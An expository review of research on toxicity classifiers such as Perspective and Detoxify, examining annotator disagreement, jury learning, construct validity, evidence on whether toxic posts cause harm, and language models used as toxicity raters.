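Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's toxicity scores with the ratings in the second study. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The researchers suggest that Perspective underestimates the toxicity of these posts much as people with more racist beliefs do. But correlations cannot show underestimation, because they would stay the same if Perspective scored every post 0.2 higher. The correlation may also be lower for people with few racist beliefs because they rated nearly all the anti-Black posts as very racist, which would leave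 little variation for the scores to match.

The difference between 0.29 and 0.17 is borderline (p = 0.056), and Sap and colleagues call the comparison a pilot. Of their 80 such comparisons, 13 were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about four, so Perspective's scores probably match some people's ratings better than others'. The largest difference, 0.22, was for posts in African American English, where the scores matched women's racism ratings better than men's.

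### Separate pools of raters

Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues at Google compared ratings from different identity groups. They took 25,500 comments from Civil Comments, a third of which mentioned African Americans and another third LGBTQ people. Five African American raters, five LGBTQ raters and five people from a control pool who were neither rated each comment, for a total of 382,500 ratings.

The differences between the pools were small. The odds of an LGBTQ rater calling a comment toxic were 1.04 times those of a control rater. If control raters called 10% of comments toxic, LGBTQ raters would call about 10.4% toxic. African American and control raters did not differ significantly on toxicity. The largest difference was for threats, where African American raters' odds of applying the label were 1.40 times those of control raters.

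The screening may partly explain why the LGBTQ figure is so much lower than Kumar and colleagues' 1.64. Candidates had to answer at least 75% of the test questions on toxicity correctly, and they saw an explanation for each wrong answer. This process would make any two pools of raters more alike.

Rater pools with similar average scores can still disagree about particular comments. Each minority pool's average rating was at least one point higher or lower than the control pool's, on the four-point toxicity scale, for about 12% of comments. Four of the five control raters called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, but none of the LGBTQ raters did. All five African American raters but no control raters objected to a comment pointing out that a killer was Black and his victims white.

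These examples come from the 100 comments with the largest differences, where coincidences are most likely to appear. Two groups of five raters from the same pool would also differ by a full point on some comments, about 11% of them if individual ratings had a standard deviation of one point. Goyal and colleagues do not report how often this happened within a pool, so it's unclear how much of the 12% reflects the raters' identity.

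They also trained a BERT model on each pool's ratings and compared AUC on three test sets:

| Test set | Perspective | Control raters | African American raters | LGBTQ raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw's template sentences | 0.994 | 0.973 | 0.972 | 0.987 |
| HateCheck | 0.664 | 0.746 | 0.709 | 0.792 |
| Civil Comments | 0.974 | 0.903 | 0.914 | 0.869 |

Goyal and colleagues conclude that a small set of ratings from people who share an identity can produce a better model than a larger set from randomly assigned raters. On HateCheck, the models trained on LGBTQ ratings and on control ratings both beat Perspective, so the raters' identity cannot be the whole explanation. Ratings from one minority did not necessarily help another. Compared with the control model, the model trained on African American ratings had a better BPSN AUC for "muslim" but a worse one for "gay" and "queer".

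*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), a newer dataset, gives a similar result. For it, 828 Americans labeled 6,822 posts about eight groups. Language models wrote most of the posts. Three members of the group concerned and three outsiders rated each post. The two sets of labels differed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders called posts toxic more often overall, but less often when the posts were about Asians.

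Perspective agreed with the group members' labels on 58.6% of the test posts, OpenAI's moderation endpoint on 63.6%, and OpenAI's o4-mini, a general language model, on 69.7%. About 60% of posts in the dataset are harmless, so a program that flagged nothing would have done about as well as Perspective.

Suvarna and colleagues then trained a Llama model on three sets of labels. Its accuracy was 75.2% with group members' labels, 72.3% with outsiders' labels and 74.9% with the majority label from all six annotators. The researchers recommend using group members' labels, but the advantage over majority labels was only about two of the 669 test posts. Including group members seems to have mattered more than excluding outsiders, at least when group members made up half of each panel.

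### Disagreement as error and as information

If annotators disagree mostly because of error, majority labels are a cheap and effective remedy. If five annotators each carelessly mislabel one comment in five, independently of each other, their majority label will be wrong on only about 6% of comments.

Majority voting among randomly chosen annotators almost always overrules a small group that has a real reason to disagree. When Goyal and colleagues ran their study, about 4.5% of Americans were LGBTQ. If five Americans were chosen at random to label each comment, about four comments in five would have no LGBTQ annotator, and about one in 1,200 would have an LGBTQ majority.

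Testing a tool against majority labels can overstate how well it works for its users. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a toxicity test in which a classifier's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once the evaluation accounted for annotators who disagreed with the majority.

Keeping annotators' disagreements in the data places a greater burden on them. Goyal and colleagues needed 15 ratings for each comment instead of five, and members of targeted groups had to read abuse about their own groups. The data must also record sensitive facts about annotators. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, lists an Indonesian dataset that reports annotators' religion, disability and presidential vote.

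Even then, members of a group may disagree with each other, as Chance and colleagues found with reclaimed slurs. A site that knows who disagrees still has to decide whether to leave the comment up.

### Juries of modelled annotators

Gordon and colleagues propose that whoever runs a site should make this choice openly, by selecting a jury. Their method trains a model on Kumar and colleagues' ratings to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment, much as a film service predicts what a viewer will like. It then works as follows:

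1. The site fills 12 seats by describing the jurors it wants, such as four Black women or six conservatives.
2. The program draws 100 juries of real annotators who fit the description.
3. It predicts each juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury, and returns the median of the 100 averages.

On a scale from 0 to 4, the predictions differed from annotators' ratings by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a classifier that predicts the same rating for every annotator. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version that used annotators' demographic traits but did not distinguish individuals had an average error of 0.81. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from modelling individuals, which is consistent with the weak results for group thresholds.

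Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the dataset's annotators, and their verdicts differed from the ordinary classifier's on 13.6% of comments. The researchers attribute the difference to the juries' greater diversity. But the jury model also predicted average ratings better than the classifier when the jurors were the people who had rated the comment, so some verdicts would probably have differed regardless of who sat on the jury. Running the jury model with the dataset's original mix of annotators would have separated the effect of the juries' makeup from the effect of switching models.

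If jurors voted like the ten annotators, a jury with seven gay members would flag the remark about gay teachers, and one with five would not. The method lets users see the jury's makeup if the site publishes it, but it cannot determine which jury is right. Gordon and colleagues warn that a site could deliberately exclude a group from the jury, or blame the jury for decisions that are the site's responsibility.

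The people juries are meant to include may be the hardest to model. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 methods of predicting individual ratings on 46 datasets. The predictions were worse for annotators who disagreed more with others. Each additional standard deviation of disagreement raised the squared error by 2.5% of its maximum, which is 0.4 for ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. People who had contributed more ratings were not significantly easier to predict.

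The methods did not include jury learning, though some, like jury learning, were based on recommender systems. The result also doesn't show that the methods fail to learn consistent minority views, because careless annotators disagree with others too, and no method can predict random answers.

### Language models as annotators

A language model could in principle supply views missing from a group of annotators without anyone being recruited. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) prompted language models to label hate speech and abuse as people with particular demographic traits. The models used only some of the traits, and their labels tended towards the aggregate view even though they were prompted to give a personal one.

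This weakness matters most for comments like the remark about gay teachers. A model told to answer as a gay man might still give the majority's answer, and the dataset would then show that a gay annotator found the remark harmless. Lowmanstone and colleagues left out language models prompted to fill in missing ratings because, in early trials, they cost too much and predicted people's ratings no better than existing methods.

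## Whether a toxicity score measures harm

A toxicity scoring tool could correctly predict every reader's rating of a comment without measuring whether the comment hurt anyone. People use toxicity scores to support at least four claims about a text, and each claim needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Readers would call the text toxic | Ratings from the site's own readers, who see the text where it appeared |
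| The text is severely toxic | Ratings of how bad it is, not only of whether it is toxic |
| The text is hate speech | Labels that follow a definition of hate speech, on texts where hate is as rare as on a real site |
| The text harms someone | A comparison between people who saw it and similar people who did not, or reports from its targets |

Most readers would call "Oh shut up, you muppet" rude, but few would call it severe, and it is not hate speech. One such reply probably does no harm, but five hundred sent to a teenager in one evening might. A tool that scores each text alone would give each reply the same score in both cases.

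### From a concept to a score

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept its users want to measure. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann and colleagues examine Perspective's validity at two steps of measurement. Researchers first turn a broad concept, such as online abuse, into a construct, a definition precise enough to test. They then build an instrument to measure it. For Perspective, the construct is Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, and the instrument is the trained model with its scores. A mistake at either step can make the score misleading.

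A high AUC on labeled comments is therefore weak evidence that a toxicity score measures harm. If the labels follow Jigsaw's annotation scheme, a high AUC shows only that the model's scores agree with that scheme. Testing on a hate speech dataset instead measures how far Jigsaw's definition of toxicity overlaps with that dataset's definition of hate speech.

Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers use the scores in three ways. Some measure toxic language with the toxicity score, as Jigsaw intended. Others use the identity attack attribute as a stand-in for hate speech and usually admit that the two differ. A third group uses the toxicity score to measure hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models without mentioning the mismatch, and this use worries Hartmann and colleagues most.

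The mismatch also occurs with Detoxify. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) quotes Jigsaw's definition and calls it "reasonable to assume" that a toxicity classifier can identify political incivility. With a threshold of 0.82, chosen by checking posts by hand, Detoxify classed 24,242 tweets by American legislators (0.8% of the total) as uncivil.

### "And" in the definition, "or" in the instructions

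Jigsaw's published definition requires a toxic comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make someone leave the discussion. But the instructions for crowd workers, which Rieder and Skop quote, describe a comment that is rude, disrespectful, unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". A worker could therefore label a comment toxic for its rudeness alone.

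Suppose that among 100 comments, six are rude and likely to drive someone away, nine are rude but would drive nobody away, and two are polite but likely to drive someone away. Only six are toxic under the published definition, while 17 are toxic under the instructions. A tool that perfectly learned the labels produced by the instructions would give high scores to nine comments that would drive nobody away.

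Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the model's labels do not match the definition its users read. The two wordings do differ, but Hartmann and colleagues don't measure how many labels the difference changed. The word "otherwise" suggests that Jigsaw considered rudeness one of the things that make people leave, and workers who read it that way may have given much the same labels under either wording. Jigsaw could have tested this by having two groups of workers label the same comments, each group using a different wording.

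"Likely to make someone leave" also doesn't specify how many people read the comment. If a comment has a 1% chance of driving away any one reader, the chance that at least one of 500 readers leaves is over 99%. On a page with ten readers, the same comment would probably drive nobody away. The number of readers can't be determined from the text alone.

### Even splits and missing context

Jigsaw normalises its scores against a set of comments of which half are toxic, so the scores overstate the chance of toxicity on a real site. A site that knows its own share of toxic comments can correct for this. The correction does not change the order of the comments, so the overstatement does not affect moderators who only use the scores to decide what to read first. But a researcher who reports the average score as the share of toxic comments can be badly wrong.

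Missing context is harder to correct. Jigsaw's crowd workers judged comments without seeing the conversation, so even a perfect model would predict how people react to a comment out of context. Rieder and Skop add that the term "toxicity" covers trolling, intent to harm and justified outrage without distinguishing them. They see the same ambiguity in the ideal of civil discussion, which can protect marginalised people from humiliation but can also require people with good reason to be angry to stay polite.

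*Incivility Does Not Exist* (2026), a report on a survey experiment in the United States, argues that incivility exists only as a perception that depends on context. Even if that is right, a tool could still measure how people perceive a text on average. But its scores would need to be labeled with the people and the context they apply to, and Perspective's scores are labeled with neither.

### Whether toxic posts drive people away

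Jigsaw had some evidence that toxic comments make people leave discussions. It had met with women targeted by Gamergate, and it cited a Pew Research Center finding that 27% of American internet users had decided not to post something after seeing someone harassed.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested the effects of hiding toxic posts. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid from one group every text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube that scored above 0.3 on Detoxify, and hid nothing from the other group. It removed about 7% of the posts, comments and replies that the first group would have seen, which lowered the average toxicity score of what they saw by 73%.

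| Outcome | Effect of hiding toxic text |
|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | 1.3 minutes a day less (9.2%) |
| Advertisements seen on Facebook | 27% fewer |
| Advertisements seen on Twitter | 6% fewer |
| Time on 38 related websites | 1.8 minutes a day more (22%) |
| Toxicity of users' own posts on Facebook | 30% lower |
| Toxicity of users' own posts on Twitter | 25% lower |

An engagement index that combined time, posts, clicks and other measures fell by 0.054 standard deviations. The effect is small, but it is evidence against the idea that toxicity drives people away. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that Jigsaw's premise is contested, and also cite studies in which toxic conversations on Twitter attracted more replies than others.

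The experiment is weaker evidence against the premise than it first appears, because someone can leave a discussion and keep using Facebook. The participants also still used these sites heavily on their computers, and anyone whom abuse had already driven off Twitter was unlikely to see the advertisement.

An average can also hide the fact that a few targeted users have left. Suppose 1,000 people each spend an hour a day on a site. Toxic posts aimed at 20 of them make all 20 quit, while the other 980 are curious about the fights and each stay three minutes longer. Total time on the site still rises by 2.9%.

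The extension may also have had some effect. *Perception of browser extension* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) describes a plan to test whether delays affect users' experience and, if so, to adjust the researchers' earlier findings. They expect no effect, based on pilot evidence.

The experiment is good evidence that toxic posts hold the attention of regular users, but it provides little evidence about whether they silence the people they target. Jigsaw's definition does not distinguish between the two groups.

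A second experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues bears more directly on harm. They showed social media posts to 4,120 people and varied how toxic the posts were. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, a rise of 18%. They were also asked how much they would want to be paid to read similar posts later. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one. They wanted about the same amount for a profane post as for its milder version, and found the profane one more entertaining.

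Hateful and profane posts can both get high toxicity scores, but in this study only the hateful ones seemed to make readers worse off. A score that combines the two cannot measure harm to readers well. However, the payments measure how unpleasant ordinary participants found the posts, and the people whom a hateful post attacks may suffer much more.

### Likelihood and severity

How many people object to a text is different from how strongly they object. Suppose ten people each rate two comments from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely toxic), and any rating above 1 counts as toxic.

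| Comment | Ratings | Share who call it toxic | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't be such a muppet | nine 2s, one 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| I know which school your daughter goes to | six 5s, four 1s | 0.6 | 3.4 |

A perfect predictor of the share would rank the insult above the threat, and a perfect predictor of the average rating would reverse that order. At a threshold of 0.7, a site that used the share would remove the insult and leave the threat online.

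The two measures probably agree more often in practice than in this example, since the worst abuse is usually easy to recognise. Perspective's severe toxicity attribute comes closer to measuring severity than the main score does, but it is still a likelihood. A score of 0.9 means that readers are likely to call the text very toxic, and a text that scores 0.5 is not necessarily half as bad.

Researchers and journalists often lose this distinction when they report averages. *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2022) applied an automated classifier to 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress and reported a 23% increase in incivility over a decade. *The mean tweets are coming from inside the House* (Los Angeles Times, 2022) correctly explains that the scores reflect the likelihood that someone would find a tweet rude or disrespectful, but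 also describes the result as a rise in the "level of incivility". A higher average could mean more rude tweets, ruder tweets, or more tweets that a few people would find rude.

### Checks against people's judgments of incivility

In *Incivility or Invalidity?* (2025), Bryan Gervais, Connor Dye and Amber Chin compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human coding of the same tweets for political incivility. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective's highest F1 at any threshold was 0.33.

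This F1 score depends partly on how rare uncivil tweets are. Suppose 20 of 1,000 tweets are uncivil, and a tool finds eight of them but also flags 20 civil ones. Its F1 is 2 × 8 / (2 × 8 + 20 + 12), or 0.33. If half of the 1,000 tweets were uncivil, a tool with the same error rates would find 200 of the 500 uncivil tweets and flag about ten civil ones, for an F1 of 0.56. A low F1 can therefore come partly from politicians being civil most of the time.

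But a researcher studying actual congressional tweets has to deal with actual rates of incivility. In the example with 20 uncivil tweets, 20 of the 28 flagged tweets are civil, so a researcher who quoted flagged tweets as examples of rude politicians would usually be wrong. The result shows that toxicity is a poor substitute for political incivility, at least as these coders understood the term. It does not show that Perspective is bad at detecting toxicity as Jigsaw defines it.

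Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) got a similar result with American news. In *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, they compared Perspective's scores with people's annotations of how civil the news was, and found toxicity models inadequate for measuring civility in news. News reports name social groups and describe violence far more often than they insult anyone, so a tool that reacts to words about groups or violence could easily misjudge them. Perspective's developers had trained it on comments, and the result shows the risk of using it on another kind of text without checking it first.

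*Correlating Self-Report and Trace Data Measures of Incivility* (Hopp, Vargo and colleagues, 2020) found that people who reported being uncivil more often in political discussions online also tended to post text that Perspective scored as uncivil. Lucas Dixon, who founded the group behind Perspective, was a co-author. The finding suggests that the scores can help to distinguish between groups of people even when they are often wrong about a single post, because some errors cancel out over many posts.

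### Hate speech on one day of Twitter

Whether a score can identify hate speech depends heavily on what share of the text is hateful. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled all the tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, taking 20,000 in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries where most tweets are in English. Three trained annotators labeled every tweet. On average, only 0.7% were hateful.

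They tested Perspective's identity attack attribute, freely available hate speech models and two small language models, and measured the average precision of each. To compute it, an auditor ranks the texts by score from highest to lowest, calculates at each hateful text what share of the texts up to that point are hateful, and averages those shares. A perfect ranking gets 100%, while a random one gets roughly the share of hateful texts in the sample, which was 0.4% for English.

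| Tweets | Perspective, older research datasets | Perspective, random tweets | Best freely available hate speech model, random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58.9% | 10.1% | 9.0% |
| French | 40.1% | 37.7% | 16.0% |
| German | 53.6% | 18.8% | 19.3% |
| Spanish | 50.9% | 34.1% | 11.6% |
| Indonesian | 65.5% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| India | 61.9% | 42.9% | 7.8% |
| Nigeria | 44.1% | 8.6% | 30.9% |

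On HateCheck's English sentences, Perspective's average precision was 95.1%, so someone who had seen only that result would have been far too optimistic.

Part of the fall in English comes from the rarity of hate, which makes a larger share of a tool's flags wrong even if its error rates stay the same. Perspective's 10.1% is also about 25 times what a random ranking would get. However, the low figure is the relevant one for a site that deletes posts automatically, because the share of deleted posts that were hateful is what matters there.

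Rudeness explains more of the fall. On average across the samples, using the best model for each, about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets were offensive but not hateful. In English, these tweets outnumbered the hateful ones at the top of the ranking. In French, where Perspective did almost as well on random tweets as on older datasets, offensive tweets were only 2.5 times as common as hateful ones. In Portuguese they were 19 times as common, and Perspective's average precision was 14.5%. One would expect this pattern if the attribute still responds to rude language as well as to attacks on a group.

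Some of the apparent errors may be disagreements about definitions. Tonneau and colleagues counted attacks on political groups as hate speech, giving "Greens are vermin" as an example. Such attacks made up 66% of the hateful tweets in the German sample, and in 10 of the 12 samples they were over-represented among those the best model missed. Jigsaw describes identity attacks as comments that target people because of their identity, and many people would not count party membership as an identity.

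Perspective beat the freely available hate speech models in every language except German, but it did much worse than one of them on Nigerian tweets. Tonneau and colleagues suggest that it did well overall because Jigsaw had built it to work on unfamiliar, real text. Its narrow lead in English is weak evidence that it is better there, because only about 80 tweets in the sample (0.4%) were hateful. The two language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, scored 4.6% and 3.5% in English. Both were small models from 2024, so their results are a poor guide to how well the best current models would do.

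Tonneau and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a hateful post is arguably more relevant to harm than the number of such posts. They had no data on views, so even perfectly accurate results would not have measured harm.

### The case for using the scores

Jigsaw's technical guidance presented the scores as likelihoods, not as measures of harm. According to Rieder and Skop, Jigsaw advised developers against fully automated moderation and against "character judgment", meaning attaching scores to people's profiles. Researchers who treated the scores as measuring hate or harm went beyond this guidance.

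Jigsaw was less modest elsewhere in its documentation, where it wrote that the models score "the perceived impact a comment might have on a conversation". A reader could reasonably take this as a claim about effects.

Many uses of a score do not require it to measure harm. El País uses Perspective to warn people before they post a comment that might be offensive. Commenters can ignore a mistaken warning, so the newspaper only needs the score to predict readers' reactions fairly well. In Rieder and Skop's interviews, someone who had used the New York Times's moderation program said that sorting by score made the work easier because moderators no longer had to expect something awful at any second.

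*HateDay* shows roughly how much sorting tweets by score can help. If moderators reviewed the 10% of tweets that the best model ranked highest, they would find between 70% and 90% of the hate in most samples. In a set of 10,000 tweets with 70 hateful ones, they would read 1,000 and find between 49 and 63, compared with about seven if they read 1,000 at random. Perspective was the best model in most samples, so its scores can help moderators find hate, even though about 95% of the tweets they read would not be hateful.

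Reviewing 10% of one day's English tweets would still mean reading 5.1 million tweets. Reviewing only the top-scoring 1% would find between 20% and 40% of the hate in most samples.

Scores are also more defensible for trends than for judging single texts, because a tool that makes the same mistakes every year can still detect a change. But its mistakes have to stay the same. An invented example compares two ways in which the share of flagged tweets could rise:

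| | First year | Later year, more incivility | Later year, more false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets that are uncivil | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Uncivil tweets that the tool flags | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Civil tweets that the tool flags | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| All tweets that the tool flags | 3.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

In both cases, the share of flagged tweets rises by 24%. In one, incivility has increased by half, so the tool understates the trend, while in the other, incivility has not changed and only false positives have increased. This could happen if politicians began to talk more about gay rights or racism, since the audits found that such subjects raise scores. A researcher can check for this by having people code a sample of tweets from each year and comparing the tool's error rates across years.

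That precaution applies to the 23% rise reported by Frimer and colleagues. They may well be right that politicians became ruder. But the test by Gervais and colleagues, which also used congressional tweets, found a low F1, so readers should want evidence that the errors stayed constant over the decade.

*Elite Political Discourse has Become More Toxic in Western Countries* (Törnberg and Chueri, 2025) reports a marked increase in toxic discourse over five years in nearly 18 million tweets by parliamentarians from 17 countries. With so many countries, a change of topic in one of them is less likely to explain the whole rise, though a subject such as immigration can come up in many parliaments at once.

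Perspective's openness also counts in its favour. Jigsaw published training data, evaluations and reports on its own failures, and let outsiders send the tool any sentence. Rieder and Skop credit it for this, but the only published model card they found was for the English toxicity model, and they note that the makeup of the data behind the main models was never fully clear. Hartmann and colleagues accept that their review concentrates on the tool's well-known faults and may neglect cases where it worked well.

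The defence that Perspective gave researchers a common standard is weaker. Using one tool made many studies comparable, and academic alternatives were often worse. But if two studies use a tool that over-flags a dialect, their agreement about that dialect is not evidence that they are right. Comparability also depended on the tool staying the same, and Perspective's users never had a fixed version.

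### Language models that rate severity

Jigsaw's closure notice mentions "various tools" inspired by Perspective but names none, so researchers are choosing their own replacements. Some use a language model to rate a text's toxicity. Joh, Li and Hemsley (2025), in *How Growing Toxicity Manifests*, rejected Perspective because its scores express likelihood. They instead had Google's Gemma 3 4B rate about 4.65 million X posts about immigration on a scale from 1 to 5, at a cost of $20.52.

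Joh and colleagues first compared two models' scores with human ratings on an existing set of English texts. The correlation was 0.77 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano and 0.72 for Gemma, which they chose because it cost almost ten times less. This is reasonable agreement for a subjective task, but Gemma's scores leave about half of the variation in human ratings unexplained. They did not report Perspective's correlation on the same texts, so the comparison cannot show that Gemma was better than Perspective. The texts also came from a different source than the posts about immigration that they wanted to study.

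A correlation also cannot show that the steps on the scale are equal. Joh and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, which puts 2 at 25 and 3 at 50. On that scale, moving from harmless posts to mild sarcasm raises a user's score as much as moving from serious insults to threats. If readers see the second change as much worse, the average will not reflect that.

Asking for severity at least matches the question to the claim. Researchers could also collect the needed evidence fairly easily, by having people rate a few hundred of their own posts for severity, with the conversation visible, and reporting how well the model's ratings agree for each group and dialect. If the model rated AAE posts as more severe than AAE speakers did, its severity ratings would have the same bias as earlier toxicity scores.

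### Policies written as prompts

Another approach is to write down exactly what the model should look for. Motte, who studied tweets by members of Congress between 2017 and 2022, kept Perspective's toxicity score as the main measure but also gave a language model a definition written for political speech. The definition explicitly excludes respectful criticism. Guard models such as ShieldGemma similarly use a policy instead of a fixed idea of toxicity.

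Written definitions can be adapted to a community. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, studied fans of otome games, romance games made mainly for women. They adopted Perspective's definition but added that swearing or strong dissatisfaction does not make a complaint about a game or its story toxic unless the complaint includes a direct insult, slur, threat or harassment. They labeled 4,308 posts by hand, and their best language-model detector reached an F1 of 0.82 on the Chinese site Weibo and 0.78 on Reddit, clearly outperforming Perspective and OpenAI's moderation endpoint.

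The comparison somewhat favours the language models, because researchers can explain a special rule to them but not to Perspective. That is an advantage for someone studying these fans, but it is not evidence that the language models would better predict other readers' reactions.

A model may also fail to apply a clear definition. In Chance and Chang's tests of reclaimed slurs, models given a longer prompt repeated its vocabulary but did not necessarily judge the texts better. Earlier adversarial tests had shown the need for such checks. In *Critical Perspectives*, Rosenblatt, Piedras and Wilkins compared Perspective with prompts for GPT-3 on a set of difficult texts and found that Perspective failed seriously in several categories of toxicity. They chose the texts to expose weaknesses, so the results cannot establish how either tool would perform on an ordinary site.

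Hartmann and colleagues worry that researchers document their prompts no better than Jigsaw documented its model versions, even though a small change in wording can alter the results. They recommend downloadable models with fixed versions, published prompts and settings, and human labels where possible. They think no available classifier both allows exact replication and has clear documentation of what it measures and where that measurement stops being valid.

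For the longer term, Hartmann and colleagues want several tools under shared control, each measuring one construct. The tools would use information about the speaker, the target and the conversation, and their scores would reflect how much people agree. They would measure readers' judgments better than Perspective does, but agreement among readers is not a measure of severity or harm. They would also require more personal data about the people who write and receive abuse, which Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge is a problem. Hartmann and colleagues have not built such tools or estimated their cost.

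Evidence of harm would have to come from the people affected. Researchers could adapt the browser experiment by hiding only hateful posts from one group of users and only profane posts from another. They would need to recruit enough members of the targeted groups, including people who had stopped posting, and ask about their wellbeing as well as record their time online. They could then test whether a tool's scores predict which posts do the most harm.
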